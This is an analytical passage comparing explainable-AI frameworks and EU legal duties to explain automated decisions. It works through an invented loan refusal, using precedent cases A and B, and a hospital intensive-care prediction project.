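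However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Although Annex III arguably identifies them already, Article 111, which was also amended, exempts the operators of high-risk systems in use before the new rules apply, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption seems to cover every system now in use, so a bank that kept its scoring model unchanged might owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

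Enforcement is also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise certain AI systems. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, although it too may change under amendments the European Commission has proposed. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide for businesses, forecasts agreement on the remaining proposals in the first half of 2027.

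### Matching legal parties to roles

The table matches the legal parties with Tomsett et al.'s roles and Langer et al.'s classes.

| Legal party | Role (Tomsett et al.) | Class (Langer et al.) | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Creator | Developer | A company can be the provider of a system that a contractor built |
| Deployer | Operator and executor | Deployer | The organisation has the legal duty, but its staff use the system |
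| Controller | No fixed role | Usually deployer | In CK's case it was the credit agency, not the company that refused her |
| Data subject | Decision-subject or data-subject | Affected party | Only people facing an automated decision are owed its logic |
| Affected person | Decision-subject | Affected party | Article 86 excludes people whom the decision affects only slightly |
| Authority or court | Examiner | Regulator | It can also decide what other people may see |

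Tomsett et al. use "data subject" for people whose data trained the system, but under the GDPR the term covers anyone whose personal data an organisation uses. It therefore includes both a loan applicant and the past borrowers in the training data. The borrowers can ask for their own data, but they have no right to an explanation of how those data affect decisions about others, though Tomsett et al. thought some of them might want one.

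CK's case also shows how hard it can be to identify the executor. The phone company used the score to refuse her, so it was the executor by Tomsett et al.'s definition. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court had held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The agency that produced CK's score therefore had to explain it. This helps CK, because the phone company may not have known how the agency calculated it.

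More fundamentally, the roles and classes describe what people need, but the law must also specify who has to provide it. A framework can list CK as a decision-subject who wants reasons without identifying whom she should ask. Langer et al. come closer by including legal compliance among deployers' desiderata, but a deployer's wish to comply does not determine which organisation has the duty to explain.

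Langer et al. treat users as a separate class, but Hummel et al. point out that the AI Act has no consistent term for them. A doctor who uses a diagnostic system is part of the hospital's "staff" in one article and a "natural person" in another. Article 13 requires the provider to inform the hospital, so the doctor depends on the hospital to pass the information on. Hummel et al. also note that the Act lets some providers certify their own systems, so a developer can sometimes act as its own regulator.

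### Choosing explanations for an intensive care unit

Hummel and colleagues tried to combine the legal parties with Langer et al.'s classes in a project where they are helping to develop software for intensive care units. The software predicts how long a patient will need to stay and the risks of death and readmission. When a unit is full, staff can use these predictions to decide which patients to move to another ward.

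The team chose an explanation method in four steps:

1. They held a workshop with clinicians and machine learning researchers, interviewed clinicians and followed one on ward rounds.
2. They assigned the people involved to Langer et al.'s classes and listed their desiderata. Clinicians, for example, wanted a system they could understand and trust appropriately, while patients needed correct and fair decisions.
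3. They matched the classes with the parties in the AI Act and worked out each party's duties. They concluded that the software is high-risk, so the hospital must assess its effects on patients' fundamental rights.
4. They narrowed down the methods. The model is a deep neural network, so it needs post-hoc explanations. Clinicians decide about one patient at a time, so the explanations should be local. Retraining may change the network's structure, so the method has to work with different networks.

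This left four methods, including SHAP and LIME. The researchers illustrate the result with a SHAP heatmap of the five factors that most affected one patient's predicted stay. Its colours show whether each factor lengthened or shortened the predicted stay at each hour. The researchers suggest comparing the methods on properties such as faithfulness and complexity, but report no such comparison.

The procedure is more concrete than Langer et al.'s original example, but only the clinicians' desiderata influenced the choice. A heatmap for one patient can't show whether the software treats patients fairly. Hummel and colleagues also expect SHAP to make clinicians less likely to follow predictions uncritically, a risk that the Act's risk management rules require providers to address. That expectation needs testing, since Hunsicker and colleagues found that people who saw charts of the features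 behind a wrong score followed it more closely.

Hummel and colleagues argue that the AI Act neglects affected parties and that explanation methods can fill the gap by helping clinicians talk to patients. Their analysis leaves out Article 86, which would let a patient ask the hospital directly for an explanation. The heatmap would provide only part of that explanation, because it shows why the software predicted a short stay but not how much the prediction counted in the doctor's decision to move the patient.

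### Arguments and the procedure actually applied

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, compare explanations based on examples, rules, combinations of the two, and arguments to find which kind suits the law best. They favour arguments because legal claims are always open to objections and exceptions, which an argumentation framework can represent. They conclude that explanations by example or rule cannot be challenged, and so do not meet the legal requirements.

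That conclusion is too strong. Prajescu and Confalonieri classify counterfactuals as explanations by example, but the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that this kind of information might be enough. People can also challenge a decision by using a counterfactual, such as a case in which the bank approves a larger loan.

One of the paper's examples shows both an advantage and a danger of arguments. A publisher sues a blogger for quoting a new book. The blogger replies that he named the book and its author and used short extracts for criticism. The publisher answers that the extracts revealed the main plot points and the article discouraged people from buying the book. Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that the publisher wins.

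Under Dung's rules, however, neither side's main claim survives. The blogger's reply that he named the book and its author attacks the publisher's claim of unlawful use, and nothing attacks that reply. The argument about discouraged buyers defeats the blogger's claim that he obeyed the law. The mistake is probably in how the researchers set up the arguments, since naming a source does not by itself make quotation lawful. Anyone can find the mistake by following the attacks, which supports the researchers' view that arguments are open to challenge, but a blogger who trusted the stated result would be misled.

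In a second example, a customer wants his bank to refund an unauthorised payment. Each argument promotes a value, and the customer wins because the court ranks customer protection first. If the court ranked fairness first, the bank would win on the same arguments. Showing the ranking gives the losing side something specific to dispute, but only if someone has the power to change it.

Prajescu and Confalonieri's most useful point is that legal explanations should be both descriptive, reporting how the system reached its output, and persuasive, arguing for the outcome. The Court's phrase "actually applied" makes description compulsory under Article 15 of the GDPR. Prajescu and Confalonieri did not test their explanations with judges or the public.

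An argument from precedents like Prakken and Ratsma's would therefore not be enough on its own, because it need not follow the model's workings. It could satisfy a duty to give reasons if a loan officer had relied on it in making the decision. It might then count among the "main elements" that a deployer must explain under Article 86, although the deployer would still have to explain the system's role. Nobody could have relied on an argument that software wrote after the decision. AA-CBR avoids this difficulty when it makes the prediction itself.

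SHAP and LIME may also fall short of the Court's standard where they only approximate the model, and the judgment does not specify how accurate an approximation must be. A counterfactual that the agency has checked by rerunning the model is safer, but the Court left the national court to decide whether such information is enough.

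## One refused loan analysed with all four frameworks

Applying the four frameworks to the same decision shows what each one contributes. In this invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model, trained on the bank's earlier decisions, recommends refusal, and the bank follows the recommendation. Two of those earlier decisions, A and B, concern people much like her.

| | Applicant | A | B |
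|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €32,000 | €31,000 |
| Debt ratio (share of income spent on debts) | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Missed payments | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Outcome | Refused | Refused | Granted |

A high income and a long time in the job count in favour of a loan, while a high debt ratio and missed payments count against it. The applicant is closer on all four features to B, who got the loan, than to A, who was refused. But she earns less than B and owes more, so the refusal is not obviously wrong.

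### Who is involved

Tomsett and colleagues include a loan among their scenarios. The applicant is the decision-subject, and the creators are the bank's developers or an outside company. The operators are the staff who deal with customers. They tell the applicant the result, but they follow rules that senior colleagues have set, so the senior colleagues are the executors. The data-subjects are earlier applicants, including A and B, and anyone else whose data the lender has obtained. The examiners are the regulator and the financial ombudsman. (The paper lists these two under a second "Executors" heading, which is evidently a slip.)

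Treating the senior staff as executors is reasonable but fits the framework's advice badly. According to the framework, executors need explanations of outputs and rarely need information about a model's internals. These staff set their rules before the application arrived and may never see it. To set a sensible cut-off, they need to know how the model behaves across all applicants, so an explanation of one refusal would be of little use.

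*The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study that also uses a loan, includes another person whom the scenario leaves out, the bank's internal legal consultant. Participants answered a questionnaire about the explanations from the consultant's point of view. The closest role is examiner, because the consultant checks compliance. But the ombudsman is also an examiner and, unlike the consultant, doesn't work for the bank.

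The roles bring out two conflicts. In the first, the applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that she will game the system. The risk of gaming depends on the feature. She could move a debt into her partner's name before reapplying, which would lower her debt ratio without making her a safer borrower. It would be much harder to fake six years in a job. The lender therefore has some reason to be guarded about how it treats debt, but hardly any to hide that job stability counts.

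The second conflict is the same as in the bail scenario. The details of A and B would help her judge the refusal, but they include other people's incomes and debts. The framework helps the bank notice both conflicts before it chooses an explanation, but does not resolve them or provide anything to send her.

### Audiences, goals and techniques

For the same loan, the review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues yields a list of audiences and the goals it assigns to them.

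| Audience | Goals |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Trustworthiness, informativeness, fairness, accessibility, interactivity, privacy awareness |
| Loan officer | Trustworthiness, causality, transferability, informativeness, confidence, interactivity |
| Regulator | Causality, informativeness, confidence, fairness, privacy awareness |
| Managers | Causality, informativeness, confidence, accessibility |
| Developers and product owners | Transferability, informativeness, confidence, accessibility |

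The applicant has six goals, which the review does not rank. The bank would have to ask her, or people like her, whether she cares more about fairness or about helping to improve the model (accessibility). She seems unlikely to choose accessibility just after a refusal.

If the bank's model is a combination of decision trees, feature relevance is one candidate technique. It would give the applicant four scores, perhaps with the debt ratio counting most heavily against her. The scores could help a loan officer check whether the model relied on something sensible, but they are easy to read too much into. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) includes a test of this with an applicant called Alex, whom a lender has declined after a model gave him a credit score of 31. Participants see a local feature-importance explanation and have to decide whether it shows the most important factor for all applicants,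 and whether it shows what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. It shows neither, because it covers one person and reports how much each feature mattered, not what would happen if a feature changed. A refused applicant is very likely to ask the second question.

The bank could also explain the refusal by example, showing her either A, which makes it look normal, or B, which makes it look questionable. Both are real cases, and the review has no rule for choosing between them. *The explanation dialogues* assumes that the bank gives truthful explanations and does not try to manipulate them, but accepts that the bank's interests may differ from the customer's. Truthfulness is not enough here, because a bank that showed her only A would be telling the truth while leaving out the case that makes the refusal look questionable.

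Van den Berg and Kuiper (2020), in *XAI in the Financial Sector*, offer a more specific list. They add to the review's definition that an explanation must address the stakeholder's concerns, and they match ten kinds of content with 13 kinds of stakeholder in consumer lending. Information about the data used to train and test the system is relevant to ten of the 13, but the reasons for a particular outcome, such as this refusal, are relevant to only five. They discussed the framework with a focus group from the financial sector, but say that it still needs validation.

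They also separate the person who explains from the person who receives the explanation. A loan officer who has to answer the applicant's questions may need to know how the system works in general as well as why it refused her. The bank may therefore need one explanation for the officer and another for the applicant.

### From a wish for fairness to a comparison

Langer and colleagues start from something that the applicant wants. Suppose she wants to judge whether the refusal was fair. Working backwards through their chain gives the following steps:

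1. **Desideratum.** She wants to be able to tell whether the bank treated her fairly, which is the epistemic facet of fairness. She also wants the treatment to be fair, which is the substantial facet.
2. **Meaning.** For her, fairness means that the bank treats similar applicants alike.
3. **Understanding.** She has to be able to tell whether people with no better an application than hers got loans.
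4. **Information.** She needs the details and outcomes of comparable applications.
5. **Method.** The bank needs a method that finds such applications and shows how they differ from hers.

These steps rule out a list of feature scores, because she could learn that her debt ratio counted against her and still not know whether the bank had lent to other people with the same ratio. They also rule out a counterfactual on its own. Even if she knew that a higher income would have secured the loan, she would not know whether the bank asked others for that income.

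The second step matters most. Langer and colleagues expect affected parties to focus on individual fairness and regulators on more general notions of fairness, but an applicant can care about those too. If she suspects that the bank refuses women more often than men, A and B cannot help her, and she needs the refusal rates for women and men with similar finances. The bank can't tell from her position as an affected party which kind of fairness she means.

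The chain produces a specification of what the explanation has to enable her to do. Someone else then has to write the explanation.

### The argument over A and B

Prakken and Ratsma's method fits this specification. With A and B as precedents, the proponent defends the refusal by citing A, whom the bank turned down despite a higher income and a lower debt ratio than the applicant's. The opponent can attack this citation in two ways.

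| Attack on A | Reply |
|---|---|
| *Worse*: the case for refusal is weaker than it was with A, because she has one missed payment instead of two and six years in her job instead of two | *Compensates*: her income is €2,000 lower and her debt ratio is five points higher, which makes up for this |
| *Counterexample*: the bank granted B's application | *Transformed*: with the first reply in place, A fits her case completely |

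The opponent has no further moves, so the proponent wins, but neither precedent forces the outcome. The applicant is better than A in two respects, and A would force a refusal only if she were better in none. She is also worse than B in two respects, and B would force a loan only if she were worse in none.

The bank could turn the result into a short letter to the applicant. It might say that the bank had earlier refused someone who earned more and owed less than she did, but who had missed more payments and spent less time in their job. It could explain that this refusal supports hers only if her lower income and higher debt outweigh her better payment record and longer time in the job. It should add that the bank had lent to someone with the same number of missed payments and slightly less time in the job. None of the other three frameworks produces text of this kind. The letter would give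 her a specific claim to dispute, but it would not explain how the model reached its recommendation.

If the model had recommended a loan, the proponent could have won just as easily by citing B and claiming that her extra year in the job made up for €1,000 less income and three more points of debt. This seems no harder to believe than the argument for refusal. The method records only which applicant is better on each feature, so it leaves out that she is closer to B on all of them.

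The reply to B is also flawed, because the altered precedent it uses contradicts B. *Compensates* gives A the applicant's values only where the case for refusing her is weaker, so A becomes an imaginary person whom the bank refused, with an income of €32,000, a debt ratio of 40 per cent, one missed payment and six years in the job. But this person is at least as good as B on every feature, and the bank lent to B. Copying all four of the applicant's values into A would avoid the contradiction, but the altered precedent would then be her own refusal, which is the decision in dispute.

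The comparison with B also gives her a target based on the bank's past decisions. If she raised her income to €31,000 and cut her debt ratio to 42 per cent, she would be at least as good as B on every feature, and B would force a loan. The model might still refuse her, so the bank should run it on the new figures before offering them as advice.

### When past practice contradicts the refusal

Suppose that B had an income of €29,000, a debt ratio of 46 per cent, one missed payment and five years in the job, and that the bank still granted the loan.

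| | Applicant | New B | Applicant compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €29,000 | Better |
| Debt ratio | 45% | 46% | Better |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| Years in current job | 6 | 5 | Better |

The applicant is at least as good as B on every feature, so B now forces a loan. Nothing forces a refusal, because she is still better than A in two respects. The bank can uphold the refusal only by accepting that it has treated a stronger applicant worse than a weaker one. In Prakken and Ratsma's terms, adding her refusal to the case base makes the case base inconsistent.

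The proponent still wins the game. Prakken and Ratsma write that this requires an empty reply when the precedents force the opposite outcome, and that such a weak reply at least informs the recipient of the conflict. No empty reply is needed here, because her income is still lower than A's and her debt ratio still higher, so the proponent can give the same answer as before. A letter that contained only the argument about A would read the same in both versions of the case, although she has a much stronger complaint in one of them. The software should therefore always state which outcomes the precedents force and show the precedent that forces them.

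The conflict gives her good reason to ask questions but does not prove that the bank made a mistake. B may have asked for a smaller loan or had a guarantor, and the four features cover neither. The bank may also have tightened its rules since it approved B's loan, perhaps because borrowers like B failed to repay. Any of these would be a legitimate answer, but the bank would have to provide it.

The cases of A and B record what the bank decided, not who repaid. This helps her, because a bank that claims to treat people consistently should be able to explain why it departed from an earlier decision. But past decisions can't show whether the bank was right. Nobody knows whether A would have repaid, since A never got the money.

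Researchers could also use the two versions of B to run the test that Langer and colleagues' chain requires. They could show each version to half the participants, then ask whether the bank had treated the applicant consistently with its earlier decisions. If both halves gave the same answers, the explanation would have failed to produce the understanding she needs, however much people liked it.

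#### What the letter would still lack

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a refused borrower needs a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of reasoning that connects them. Weights and formulas do not provide this. They can also mislead, since income might carry the most weight in the model overall while credit history decided a particular case. Górski compares the bank to a judge who follows an expert witness but still has to give reasons for the judgment, and can't just report that the expert decided the matter.

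The argument about A and B only partly meets this standard, because it has facts and a chain of reasoning but no rules. A loan officer would have to add the rules, such as any limit on debt in the bank's policy. The officer would also have to say how far the bank relied on the model, since a justification written afterwards does not meet the Court of Justice's standard for fully automated decisions.

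Górski also identifies a more specific legal basis for her request than the AI Act. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, including its logic, whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. In his view, this right displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring. It also has a lower threshold than the GDPR's rules on decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

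### The frameworks compared

| | Tomsett and colleagues | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Langer and colleagues | Prakken and Ratsma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Who is involved, and what does each need to know? | For which audience and goal is the system explained? | What does this person want, and how could an explanation help? | How can earlier cases support this output? |
| **Output for the loan** | Six roles and two conflicts | Goals for five audiences and a menu of techniques | A specification: let her compare her case with others | An argument from A, with its assumptions and a counterexample |
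| **Evidence** | Scenarios that the researchers discussed | A review of about 400 publications | A review of more than 100 publications, most of which did not test the claimed benefits | Proofs and tests on three data sets, without users |
| **Strengths** | Includes people whose data trained the model; exposes conflicts early | Broad catalogue; ties clarity to the recipient | Links method to purpose; helps to locate failures | Produces content that she can dispute; can reveal inconsistent decisions |
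| **Gaps** | Does not choose a method or settle conflicts | No route from audience to technique | Does not write the explanation; hard to refute | Need not match the model's reasoning; can defend almost any output |

The kinds of evidence differ because the frameworks make different kinds of claim. A proof can establish when a precedent requires a loan to be granted, but not that applicants care about fairness.

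#### Where A and B disappear

Only Tomsett and colleagues include A and B as people with interests of their own. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list privacy awareness as a goal, but assign it to regulators and to people affected by the model's decisions. None of Langer and colleagues' five classes covers someone whose only connection with this refusal is that the model learned from their record. Van den Berg and Kuiper's 13 kinds of stakeholder in lending do not include past borrowers either, although they do include the Dutch data protection authority, which could act on the borrowers' behalf.

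Prakken and Ratsma's method needs A and B, but only as evidence. A bank that used it without first listing the data-subjects could easily reveal one customer's finances to another. Removing customers' names may not be enough if the applicant lives in a small town and knows who was recently refused a loan.

#### Two meanings of transparency

The frameworks also use the same words for different things. Tomsett and colleagues define transparency as how much information a system provides about its internal workings and training data. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent if people can understand it by itself. The same system can therefore be transparent under one definition but not the other.

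| System | Transparent by Tomsett et al.'s definition? | Transparent by Arrieta et al.'s definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A deep neural network whose internal values and training data the bank publishes | Yes | No |
| A three-line scorecard that the bank keeps secret | No | Yes |

The frameworks also define interpretability differently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as a passive characteristic of a model, close to transparency, so the secret scorecard is interpretable. Tomsett and colleagues define it as how much of the available information a particular person can obtain and use, so the scorecard is uninterpretable to the applicant, who has never seen it.

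Langer and colleagues treat transparency as something stakeholders want from a system, and say people must understand the system before they perceive it as transparent. Van den Berg and Kuiper distinguish between transparency as a model that people can understand and transparency as openness about the model's use. They point out that a company can have an easily understood model and still not tell customers that it uses AI.

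This matters when a bank buys a scoring system, because a supplier could meet a contract's "transparency" requirement by handing over millions of numbers, or by building a simple model and refusing to show it to anyone outside the bank. The contract should specify what the supplier will disclose and who must be able to understand it.

### Using the frameworks together

The frameworks mostly address different stages of the same task, so the bank can use them in sequence. Van den Berg and Kuiper recommend starting with the stakeholders, then deciding what kind of explanation they need, and only then choosing a method. For the refused loan, this becomes:

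1. **List the roles.** Use Tomsett et al.'s model to identify everyone with an interest, including A and B, and decide provisionally what each may see.
2. **Describe the audience.** Use Arrieta et al.'s definition to record what the applicant can be expected to understand, and the catalogue to list techniques that work with the model.
3. **Establish the purpose.** Use Langer et al.'s chain to find out what she wants, work out what she has to understand, and plan a test.
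4. **Produce the content.** If she wants to compare her treatment with that of others, use Prakken and Ratsma's method. If she wants to know what to change, use a counterfactual instead.

The bank then has to return to the first step, because the content may conflict with the limits on access. If it rounded incomes to the nearest €5,000 to protect A and B, all three people would appear to earn €30,000. This would change the argument by removing one of the two points the bank used to distinguish the applicant from A, and one of the two ways in which she is worse than B. It would be safer for the software to use the exact figures and for the letter to say only that A earned somewhat more. The applicant would then have to trust the bank's comparison, unless an ombudsman could check the figures for her.

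The last step may also take some preparation, because Prakken and Ratsma's method handles only two outcomes. A bank that offers loans at many interest rates would first have to turn its decisions into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant got the standard rate.

Often one framework is enough. A bank deciding who should have access to a new system's records can use the six roles alone, since it is not yet explaining any decision. An engineer looking for faults in a model already knows the audience and purpose, and may need only the review's catalogue of techniques. If customers complain that they can't tell from a bank's explanations why it refused them, Langer et al.'s chain can help the bank find which step is failing without a new list of stakeholders.

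Prakken and Ratsma's method can be enough for a complaints officer who wants to know whether a refusal fits the bank's earlier decisions. With the second version of B, the software would identify the earlier loan that the bank has to account for. The officer, who may already be allowed to see the records of A and B, could then check B's file for a guarantor or a smaller loan, which the applicant could not do herself.
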